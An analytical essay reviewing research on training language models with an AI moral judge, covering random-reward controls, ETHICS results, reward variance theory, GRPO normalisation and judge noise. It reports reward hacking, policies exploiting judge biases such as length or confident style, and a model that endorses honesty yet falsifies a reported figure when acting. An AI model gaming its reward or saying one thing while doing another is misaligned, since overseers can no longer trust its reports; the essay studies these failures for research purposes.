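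Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model, or harmed it. It attributed the difference to test problems in Qwen's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and has found gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that random rewards have also made reasoning worse in some experiments.

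*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a more general explanation, that random rewards can bring out skills the starting model already has. In one experiment, each training prompt was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent.

These results make Singh's control more valuable, because a model's improvement after training doesn't show that the reward contained any information. Singh, unlike An and Du, checked whether it did. But the effect of random rewards depends on the model, and Singh tried them only on the 27B Gemma. They might have had some effect on the 9B Gemma or on Llama.

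A reward that isn't random can also lack relevant information, if it depends on what the policy writes but not on whether the answer is correct. Shao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was, and its score rose by 13.8 points. When they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution, its score rose by 24.1 points.

Singh did not run a control with a structured non-moral judge. The random reward shows that the judge's score must be related to the policy's answers, but not that the relationship must be moral. A judge that scored clear writing, for example, would also consistently reward some answers over others. Singh acknowledges that part of the benefit over the action reward may come from imitating the judge and not from moral content. The action reward would need a separate control, a non-moral reward given equally rarely.

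### What the human labels show

ETHICS is the only test in the study with labels from people outside the research group. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced it. Singh used 100 questions on whether an action is wrong and 100 on whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable. People seem to agree widely on the answers to the first kind. When ten annotators in India relabelled each short example in that part of the test set, their majority verdict matched the American label 93.9 percent of the time.

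In the main experiment, the 27B Gemma's accuracy fell from 78.0 percent to 66.5 percent with either moral reward, or 23 more wrong answers out of 200. The 95 percent intervals overlap slightly, but later runs with five seeds showed nearly the same drop, while both random-reward runs stayed at about 78 percent. Singh checked that the models' answers were still readable, so the fall reflects changed verdicts. Only the 27B model's accuracy fell this way, while the 9B Gemma gained two points or slightly more and Llama's score hardly changed.

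The two morally trained 27B models were on average about 2.6 points more accurate with hostile instructions than with none. Training may have made them too quick to condemn actions or reject excuses, and the hostile instructions may have partly reversed this. Testing this explanation would require a breakdown of the errors by type, but Singh reports only overall accuracy here.

The fall in ETHICS accuracy is evidence against the idea that moral rewards improved the model's moral judgment in general. It isn't evidence against the judge in particular, because a rule that involved no judge caused the same fall. ETHICS accuracy also measures only verdicts, so Singh's policy could have given worse verdicts with better reasoning, or the reverse, without the score showing it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which builds a new test from ETHICS, also records people's and models' moral grounds,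 since two parties can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

The stories on which the models improved have weaker labels. A single research group assigned the numbers for harm, deception and the rest, and Singh didn't formally measure agreement between annotators. Singh argues that this matters less for comparisons between models than for the absolute scores. That is true of errors that affect all models equally, such as numbers that are too high throughout. But if the annotators favoured a type of action that moral training also encourages, such as reporting every wrongdoing to the authorities, the trained models would look better than they are. For stories like the one about the child's medicine, most people would probably rank the actions similarly, and a drop in degradation from 0.175 to 0.030 is too large to attribute to careless labels. The most cautious interpretation is that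 the models became much better at ignoring instructions to be immoral, which is useful but isn't the same as reasoning well about moral questions.

### Moral language and moral behavior

Singh worries that rewarding moral reasoning can teach a model to talk about ethics without acting on it, and calls this the "articulacy-commitment gap". According to Singh, the gap was largest in the 2B model, where the judge's nearly constant score rewarded moral language but gave the policy no incentive to change its actions.

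Besides relying on 2B figures of unknown origin, this explanation is flawed because a nearly constant score gives the policy no training signal to change its language either. A judge can teach moral language only by scoring answers that contain it higher than answers that don't, which makes the scores vary. The spread could have become small after the policy learned to write what the judge scores highly, but checking this would require the scores from the start of training.

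Some models that nobody trained on a moral game also show signs of such a gap. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. (This is Smriti Singh, not Arth Singh, who ran the prisoner's dilemma study.) They classified the reasoning by the six stages of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86 percent of the models' answers were at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. Most models made choices consistent with their reasoning, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices typical of lower stages.

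Kasat and colleagues also used a language-model judge to classify the answers. They compared three judge models, which shows whether the judges agree with each other but not whether people would agree with them. If their classification is right, it suggests why a moral judge's scores may hardly vary. When nearly every answer already appeals to dignity and universal rights, a judge that rewards such appeals has little basis for scoring the answers differently.

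Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured the gap between a model's moral verdicts and its choices without using a judge of moral quality. The study put each of 248 scenarios to a model in two separate conversations. In one, the model said which action was right for a person in the story, and in the other, it played that person and chose. One scenario has a hospital employee whose job depends on reporting a waiting time under 30 minutes, when the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that the employee should report the truth, but when it played the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own verdict in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening.

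The gap depended on how developers had trained the model after its initial training on text. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Singh used, had the gap. Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same starting weights, had no detectable gap. When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions came closer to their own verdicts. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, such reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 towards the rule. A judge like Singh's, which gives credit for deontological consistency, could reward a policy for this kind of rule-following even when people would want it to make an exception.

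Singh names three ways in which a policy could still exploit the judge, even when the scores vary enough to learn from:

- The policy could learn surface features that the judge happens to like, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories, without changing its actions. The score for action coherence penalises only the most blatant cases.
- It could drift towards Claude's own moral views instead of people's. With an unvalidated judge, nobody would notice the difference.
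- The gap between moral language and behavior could persist in a milder form in larger models, wherever the reward for reasoning is stronger than the pressure on actions.

The story test gives some protection against the first and third failures, because it measures choices and the choices improved. It doesn't protect against the second, because the stories' annotators never compared their views with those of a wider group. Singh concludes that ruling out these failures would require both a sparse non-moral control and a judge validated against people. Reblitz-Richardson's method could help with the third failure without human ratings of the reasoning. Running it on the same model before and after training would show whether the judge's reward had brought the model's actions closer to its stated judgments or had only changed its statements.

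## What reward variance can and cannot show

Singh used the spread of an unvalidated judge's scores as a check, and theory gives this some support. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy learns slowly from a reward that hardly distinguishes between the answers the policy is likely to give. The paper is about training language models on preferences in general, and none of its experiments involves moral reasoning, but the theorem covers any reward, including a moral judge's score.

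### Accuracy and variance

Accuracy compares a reward with the ground-truth reward. For a given prompt, it is the share of pairs of answers that both put in the same order. Reward variance doesn't involve the ground truth at all:

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)²

The reward variance for a prompt is the average squared gap between an answer's reward and the mean reward. Both averages cover the answers the policy would give to that prompt, weighted by their probability, so an answer the policy almost never writes counts for almost nothing. The variance also equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy.

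Suppose the policy has four possible answers to the landlord, all equally likely, and we know their true quality.

| | Best | Good | Weak | Worst | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Judge A | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Judge B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 1.25 |

Judge A orders all six pairs correctly but scores neighbouring answers only a hundredth of a point apart. Judge B's variance is 10,000 times as large, but it orders only three of the six pairs correctly because it ranks the best answer first and reverses the order of the other three.

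### Why low variance slows learning

Training raises the policy's average reward by moving probability from some answers to others. Suppose the policy recommends a payment plan in 60 percent of its answers to the landlord and eviction in the rest. If a payment plan scores 1 and eviction 0, moving ten percentage points from eviction to the payment plan raises the average reward by 0.1. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, the same move raises it by only 0.001, and if they score the same, it changes nothing. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO follow the slope of the average reward, which is nearly zero when the scores are this close.

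To turn this into a bound, Razin and colleagues choose a margin, c, and divide the answers into those whose reward is within c of the mean and those further away. The answers inside the margin contribute at most a constant times c to the slope. The others may have very different rewards, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most the variance divided by c². The slope is therefore at most a constant times (c + variance/c²). Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both terms equal to c, so the slope is at most a constant times that cube root.

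The ground could still become steep after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that a small variance can grow only slowly during training. This gives a minimum time for raising the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the length of the answers, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If C is the same for both judges, the minimum time is about 21.5 times as long for Judge A as for Judge B.

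The minimum applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score, because a policy that has hardly changed can't have become much better by any measure. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but training in practice estimates each gradient from a few answers.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, because the gaps between its scores can be as small as we like. Razin and colleagues also construct a very inaccurate reward that scores one good answer much higher than any other and ranks the rest in reverse order. With 100 possible answers, it ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 percent, but the policy soon learns to give the good answer. They prove this for a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number.

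Accuracy still matters, because long training on an inaccurate reward tends to end in reward hacking. It matters even more if a judge only picks the best of several finished answers and nobody trains on its scores. Then only its ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice.

Because the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, the same reward can suit one policy and not another. Suppose a judge gives 1 to answers that consider the tenant's child and 0 to the rest. The variance is 0.25 if a policy considers the child in half its answers, about 0.01 if it does so in one answer out of a hundred, and zero if it always does so. A researcher therefore can't assume that the variance measured with one policy holds for another, or for the same policy later in training.

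### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth instead of human preferences, so they could measure improvement exactly, but only as ArmoRM defines it.

They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM, varying how many of the training examples came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth reward by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This kept the answers in the same order but almost erased the differences between their scores on those prompts. They also trained on unaltered ArmoRM scores for comparison.

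| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of examples from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate but raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (each half a pass through the prompts), even the unaltered ground truth did worse as a training reward than a good imitation of it. With longer training, the imitations stopped helping sooner than the ground truth did and could make the policy worse.

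Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in ground-truth reward after one epoch. The average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation, 0.94. But six models is a small sample, and in the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which property helped. The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes from the two versions of ArmoRM.

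The correlation was also much weaker in the other experiments, which used the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Setting | Variance and rise in the reward's own score | Variance and rise in ground truth | Variance plus accuracy and rise in ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground-truth model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
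| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicts the rise in the reward's own score much better than the rise in the ground-truth score. This is partly true by construction, because if two rewards change the policy by the same amount, the one that spreads the answers' scores further apart will rise more.

Razin and colleagues then used four public reward models to train six starting policies. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with all six policies and raised its own score the most every time. It never raised the ground truth the most. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

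| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Rise in own score | Rise in ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.108 |

Of the four reward models here, the one with the lowest reward variance gave the largest true gain, and the one with the highest variance gave the smallest. A researcher who had only the judge's scores would have chosen the model with the smallest gain.

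### Variance without validity

According to the theorem, fast learning requires adequate variance, but a reward with adequate variance can still be invalid. If a judge scores answers from 1 to 4, subtracting each score from 5 gives the best answer the lowest score and the worst answer the highest. The variance stays the same, so variance alone can't distinguish the original judge from the reversed one.

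A judge that draws a new random score between 0 and 4 each time, like the random reward in Singh's control, gives every answer the same expected score. Its reward variance under the theorem is zero, because the theorem treats a reward as a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. But a researcher who calculates the variance from the scores in a training log will get about 1.33, slightly more than Judge B's. Judge noise can therefore make a reward appear to meet the theorem's condition when it doesn't.

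If the judge instead assigns each possible answer a fixed random score, the variance is real in the theorem's sense too. A policy can learn which answers have high scores, and its reward will rise, but its moral reasoning will improve only by luck.

Reward variance can also come from a judge that consistently rewards length. Suppose the judge gives one point per hundred words, up to four, and the policy writes four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a variance of 1.25, and they would be the same if the judge scored the answers again. GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and the policy learns to write longer answers. This judge would pass checks for variance and reliability without assessing moral reasoning.

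The Princeton group proved that accuracy isn't enough on its own, and their best predictor of true improvement combined accuracy with reward variance. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the idea of reward variance to training directly on preferred and rejected answers, overstates the theorem by crediting the group with establishing that variance matters more than accuracy. For an unvalidated judge, only the variance is available, because measuring accuracy requires a ground truth.

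### When higher variance is slower

More reward variance doesn't guarantee faster learning, even when the reward is perfectly valid. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, proves that the expected improvement from one update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But that improvement is in the training reward, and the result may not hold over a whole training run.

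*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, gives an example in which training stalls on mediocre answers. The best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all bad ones −1. Suppose, using percentages invented here for illustration, that the policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 93 percent and bad ones 6 percent. The mean reward is 0.694, so the best answer's advantage is 0.306 and the mediocre one's is 0.106. But the policy gives the mediocre answer 93 times as often, so training pushes it up about 32 times as strongly as the best one. The probability of the best answer falls at first. As nearly all answers become mediocre, the reward variance collapses and learning stalls.

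If the mediocre answer mistakenly gets −1 instead, the starting variance is about 0.04 rather than 0.18. But only the best answer has a positive advantage, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, the time saved can be arbitrarily large. A moral judge could cause a similar delay if it gives fairly high scores to safe answers that list considerations on both sides, and the policy already writes such answers most of the time.

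They also found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. They gave the model either half a point for each constraint it satisfied or a reward only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one. This is relevant to moral rubrics, which also give partial credit.

Ranking accuracy didn't reliably predict the gain in ground-truth reward either. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even after Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors.

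An accurate judge can give rewards that vary little. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges for science questions. A judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly constant rewards within each group of four during training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and produced a policy that did better in a separate evaluation by GPT-4o. The comparison of variances covers only eight groups, all from step 800. By then, the policy may have learned to get high scores from the larger judge, which would make the nearly constant rewards partly a result of training.

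### Does the theorem cover the episode spread?

The theorem concerns the variance in reward among a starting policy's answers to the same prompt, whereas Singh reports the spread across episodes. The Pythia experiment shows how much this difference can matter. Razin and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variances they report are roughly the shares of the total that lie within prompts. ArmoRM's was 0.256. About three quarters of its variance therefore came from scoring some prompts higher than others, which gives a policy no information about which answer to prefer.

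Without a common scale, a small variance may also reflect only the narrow range of numbers a judge uses. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 but adds no information. Razin and colleagues warn that such scaling can amplify errors in the estimated slope. The pattern of their results didn't change when they tried it.

The theorem also doesn't give a threshold below which a spread is too small, because nobody has calculated C for a real model of this kind. Even if the episode spread were the right quantity, the fivefold difference between Singh's smallest and largest figures would change the minimum time by a factor of less than three.

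The theorem applies to the whole reward, which in Singh's study included the game points. A judge with almost constant scores therefore wouldn't necessarily make learning slow, because the policy could learn quickly from the game points while the judge's scores had little effect.

### What normalisation does to a small spread

The theorem assumes that smaller differences in reward lead to smaller policy updates. GRPO breaks this link by dividing those differences by the group's standard deviation. The small constant added to the divisor, ε in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), makes little difference here. If it is 0.0001, Judge A's scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.011, produce almost the same advantages as a judge that scores the four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1. Training with this accurate judge, which should have been very slow, therefore runs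 at nearly full speed. The division also means that GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the average reward, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it.

When most answers in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and GRPO's division by it only partly makes up for this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows this for rewards of 0 and 1. The size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, and without the division it would be proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is about half as large when one answer succeeds as when eight do, so the update is about half as large under GRPO and about a quarter as large without the division.

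The benefit of dividing by the rewards' standard deviation depends on whether small reward differences reflect quality or noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that, on mathematics problems with checkable answers, this division speeds up learning by adapting the step size to each prompt, most clearly in the middle of training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards are noisy.

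Leaving out the division is also risky when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. The share of answers in the right format was 76 percent with the division and zero without it, although the accuracy of the calls was nearly the same.

Another option is to skip prompts with low variance. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured what drove the updates in each. The effect of the reward grew with the variance, while the effect of terms that don't depend on the task, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model, stayed the same. Those terms dominated on low-variance prompts, and the policy drifted towards stock reasoning that hardly depended on the question. Training only on the prompts with the most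 variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. The reward in those tasks mostly reflects real success, but with an unvalidated moral judge, the same filter could select the prompts on which the judge is most erratic. *RAR²* (2026) therefore filters out rubric criteria that give unstable results as well as those that don't distinguish between answers. On tests of medical and professional questions, its advantage over other methods was largest with the weakest judge.

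Many implementations of PPO, the algorithm Singh used, instead normalise advantages across the whole batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch has two answers to the landlord, with rewards 1 above and 1 below the value model's prediction, and two answers about a broken promise, with rewards 0.1 above and 0.1 below.

| | Landlord | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|
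| No division | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| Division within each prompt (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 |
| Division across the batch (common in PPO) | ±1.41 | ±0.14 |

Compressing all the judge's scores tenfold would shrink the advantages in the top row tenfold and leave the other rows unchanged. Batch normalisation therefore cancels the overall scale of the rewards but keeps the differences between prompts.

This could make a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma, if Singh's program normalises in this way. The 27B Gemma nearly always cooperated, so its game points hardly varied. In a batch of 32 single moves against a cooperating opponent, with a value model that predicts the average reward and a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge's part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.025. If the policy cooperates in all 32 moves, every move earns 3 game points, and normalisation scales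 the judge's small differences up to advantages of typical size 1. If the policy defects once, that move earns 4 points, and the extra point accounts for most of the variance in the batch. The judge's differences among the other moves then have a typical size of about 0.14 after normalisation, so the same judge has about a seventh of the influence it would have if every move were cooperative.

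## Separating a judge's noise from real differences between answers

The harm from normalisation depends on how much of the spread in a judge's scores is noise. A researcher can estimate part of that noise without human verdicts by changing an answer in ways that shouldn't matter and measuring how much its score changes. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for group travel plans.

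In their study, from Alibaba, judges assessed itineraries for groups whose members want different things. A judge has to estimate how well an itinerary serves each person and decide how much each person counts. Although the study isn't about morality, a judge of advice to the landlord faces the same two questions about the landlord, the tenant and the child. Deciding how much each person counts is a case of what philosophers call weighing reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, philosophers' accounts of weighing also try to distinguish different kinds of moral relevance. For example, there may be no benefit large enough to outweigh a ban on deception, so judging itineraries only partly resembles judging moral advice.

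### One plan in 55 wordings

Zheng and colleagues took five real travel queries and made versions of each for two, three, five and eight travellers. For every version they constructed a good, a medium and a bad plan, giving 60 plans in total. They made 55 reworded copies of each plan, five for each of 11 kinds of change. Some changes were mechanical, such as reordering the sections about each traveller. For others, a language model rewrote the text from a record of its facts, so that the itinerary and the requirements it met stayed the same. Three judges, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every copy from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. They also scored each unchanged plan five times.

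Gemini gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, but its scores for reworded copies of the medium and good plans for eight people had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.3 points. In one case with three travellers, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make a judge's scores more repeatable, but it doesn't make the judge less sensitive to wording. Nor does it guarantee repeatability, since Qwen and DeepSeek gave varying scores to identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such variation mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding. Singh's judge also ran at temperature 0, so we still don't know how sensitive it is to wording.

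These are the variances for medium and good plans, pooled over the three judges:

| People in the group | Exact repeats | Reworded copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

With eight people, the variance in scores was about 2.6 times as large for reworded copies as for exact repeats. The judges scored each reworded copy only once, so its variance includes repeat noise, and wording itself added about 0.68. Gemini, which had no repeat noise, also raised the ratio considerably. Averaging only the Qwen and DeepSeek figures gives a ratio of about 1.5, and for DeepSeek's medium plans the two variances were almost equal.

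The growth with group size is weaker evidence because all 60 plans come from five queries. This growth also didn't appear for bad plans, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

Zheng and colleagues assume that a person would give every copy the same score, but they report no human check of this. If the rewriting slightly changed a plan's quality, some of the variance reflected real differences. Such differences can't explain all of the variance, because mechanically reordering the travellers' sections produced a variance of 0.85 with eight people, compared with 0.34 for exact repeats (both over all judges and quality levels).

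Moral verdicts can be just as sensitive to how a story is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts, which is within the range of how often verdicts change when a model judges the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and found that all kept the core conflict. The models, such as GPT-4.1, are old by now, and they judged people's conduct rather than another model's reasoning.

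### Where the variance comes from

Zheng and colleagues describe a judge's score with this model:

score = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

Here uᵢ is how well the answer really serves person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person should have. The weights add up to 1. The judge makes an error δᵢ in estimating the person's satisfaction, its weight for that person drifts by ηᵢ, and ε is whatever noise remains. If the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent of each other and the δᵢ are independent of one another, then

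variance of score = Σ wᵢ² Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Var(ε) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ)

The first term comes from error in estimating how well each person is served, the second from drifting weights, and the third from residual noise. The last term is an interaction between the first two kinds of error.

Suppose a judge rates an answer 9 out of 10 for how well it serves a landlord and 3 for how well it serves a tenant. With equal weights, the answer scores 6. If the judge's weights drift to 60 percent for the landlord and 40 percent for the tenant, it scores 6.6. An answer rated 6 for both people scores 6 whatever the weights are. Drifting weights therefore matter most for answers that serve some people much better than others, and in many moral dilemmas every available answer does this.

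Zheng and colleagues had Gemini state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller so that they could observe the weights. Drift in the weights explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variance in the final scores, and most of the remaining noise came from the satisfaction scores. Drift could have a larger effect on individual plans. With eight people, it shifted a score by 14 percent of a standard deviation on average, and by 38 percent at the 95th percentile.

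Their theory also suggests that drift does more damage in larger groups. If everyone's weight drifts equally, the second term of the variance is

n²/(n − 1) × variance of the drift × variance of uᵢ across people

The first factor grows with the number of people, n, but each person's average weight shrinks because the weights sum to 1. From two people to eight, Gemini's drift roughly doubled as a proportion of the weight, while the average weight fell to a quarter. The absolute drift therefore fell by about half, and the product of the first two factors fell by about a third. The larger shifts with eight people must come from something else, such as wider differences in how well the plans served each traveller.

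### How often noise reverses an update

Under GRPO, noise does most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the group's mean. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the answers' true quality within the group, divided by the variance of the error in a single score. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, and with independent, normally distributed errors, Zheng and colleagues derive

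P(right direction) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where G is the number of answers in the group and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The divisor is slightly less than 1 because each answer's error also enters the group's mean, so subtracting the mean cancels part of it. For groups of eight, it is √0.875, or about 0.935.

| SNR | √SNR | Divided by 0.935 | Pushed the right way |
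|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.14 | 98% |

The closer an answer is to the group mean, the less often its advantage has the correct sign. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1, an answer half a standard deviation from the mean gets the correct sign only 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't affect how often the sign is correct, because it changes only the size of the advantage.

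Real errors aren't independent, and Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason why training may go worse than the formula predicts. This reason applies to a consistent bias, such as one towards length, but not to an error shared by all the answers in a group, because that error cancels out.

### A check for an unvalidated moral judge

The same measurements can be turned into a check on a moral judge that needs no human ratings of the answers:

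1. Draw several answers to each prompt from the policy.
2. Write several copies of each answer that keep its facts, arguments and recommendation but change the order, sentence structure and layout. Ask people to confirm, on a sample, that the copies are equivalent.
3. Have the judge score the copies with the instruction it uses in training. The average variance among copies of the same answer is the noise.
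4. For each prompt, calculate the variance across different answers, using one copy of each, and subtract the noise. Average the remainders over the prompts.

If the scores of different answers have a variance of 1.5 and copies of the same answer have a variance of 1.2, the remainder is 0.3. The SNR is then 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, the top row of the table. "The right way" now means the direction the judge's scores consistently favor, which may not be the direction of higher true quality. With few answers, the remainder can come out negative, which means the check shows no signal.

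The variance in the theorem on low variance includes score differences due to wording, because a policy can learn wording. The policy can learn about content only from the variance that remains after those differences are removed. For a judge that returned random numbers, this remainder would be about zero, because the scores of reworded copies of one answer would vary as much as the scores of different answers. Scoring exactly the same text several times would also expose that judge, but it would not expose a judge that gave each exact text a fixed random score.

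A researcher should report the judge's noise separately from the variance that remains after subtracting it, and state which policy wrote the answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that was wrong on 4.72 percent of its verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A signal-to-noise ratio also depends on that difference, so it will change as the policy trains.

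Rewording the judge's instruction is a different test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, on four general tasks. Changing the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when the judges rated items from 1 to 5, as many moral judges do. The paper also subtracts repeat noise, but warns that this can mislead. A judge that already contradicts itself has little agreement left to lose, so it can appear insensitive to wording. The paper therefore doesn't interpret results for judges whose agreement with themselves is below 0.90.

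In training, the instruction usually stays the same, so any effect it has is a stable bias instead of noise. The subtraction misses stable biases. If a judge rewards answers for naming philosophers and every copy of an answer keeps the names, the bias stays in the remainder and counts as signal. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built a preference for length into simulated ratings of written requests. Neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with simulated human raters revealed this preference, which showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the two sets of ratings with the length of each text.

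Copies that vary the suspect feature can reveal a bias, but the subtraction then counts that bias as noise, even though a policy can exploit it. Comparing the average scores for each kind of rewording avoids this problem. In *Style over Substance?*, a study of scientific peer review, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 papers in both a more confident and a more hesitant style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Singh used as a judge, scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of the papers and the hesitant one higher for 6 percent. On the original papers, it agreed with human reviewers better than they agreed with each other.

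Informal language can also lower an answer's score. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw told two older models to ignore style when grading. The models still took 1.2 to 1.9 points out of ten off essays for informal language, but hardly anything off mathematics or programming answers. Moral reasoning is closer to an essay. It is also harder to decide whether two moral answers are equivalent, since hesitation about a hard dilemma may be part of what makes an answer good.

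### Fixing the weights beforehand

Averaging repeated scores reduces random noise, but the average still reflects the judge's usual weighting of criteria, which may not be the one the researcher wants. If the judge always gives the same answer the same score, averaging changes nothing. *reWordBench* (2025) instead trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made them more robust to other changes to the input.

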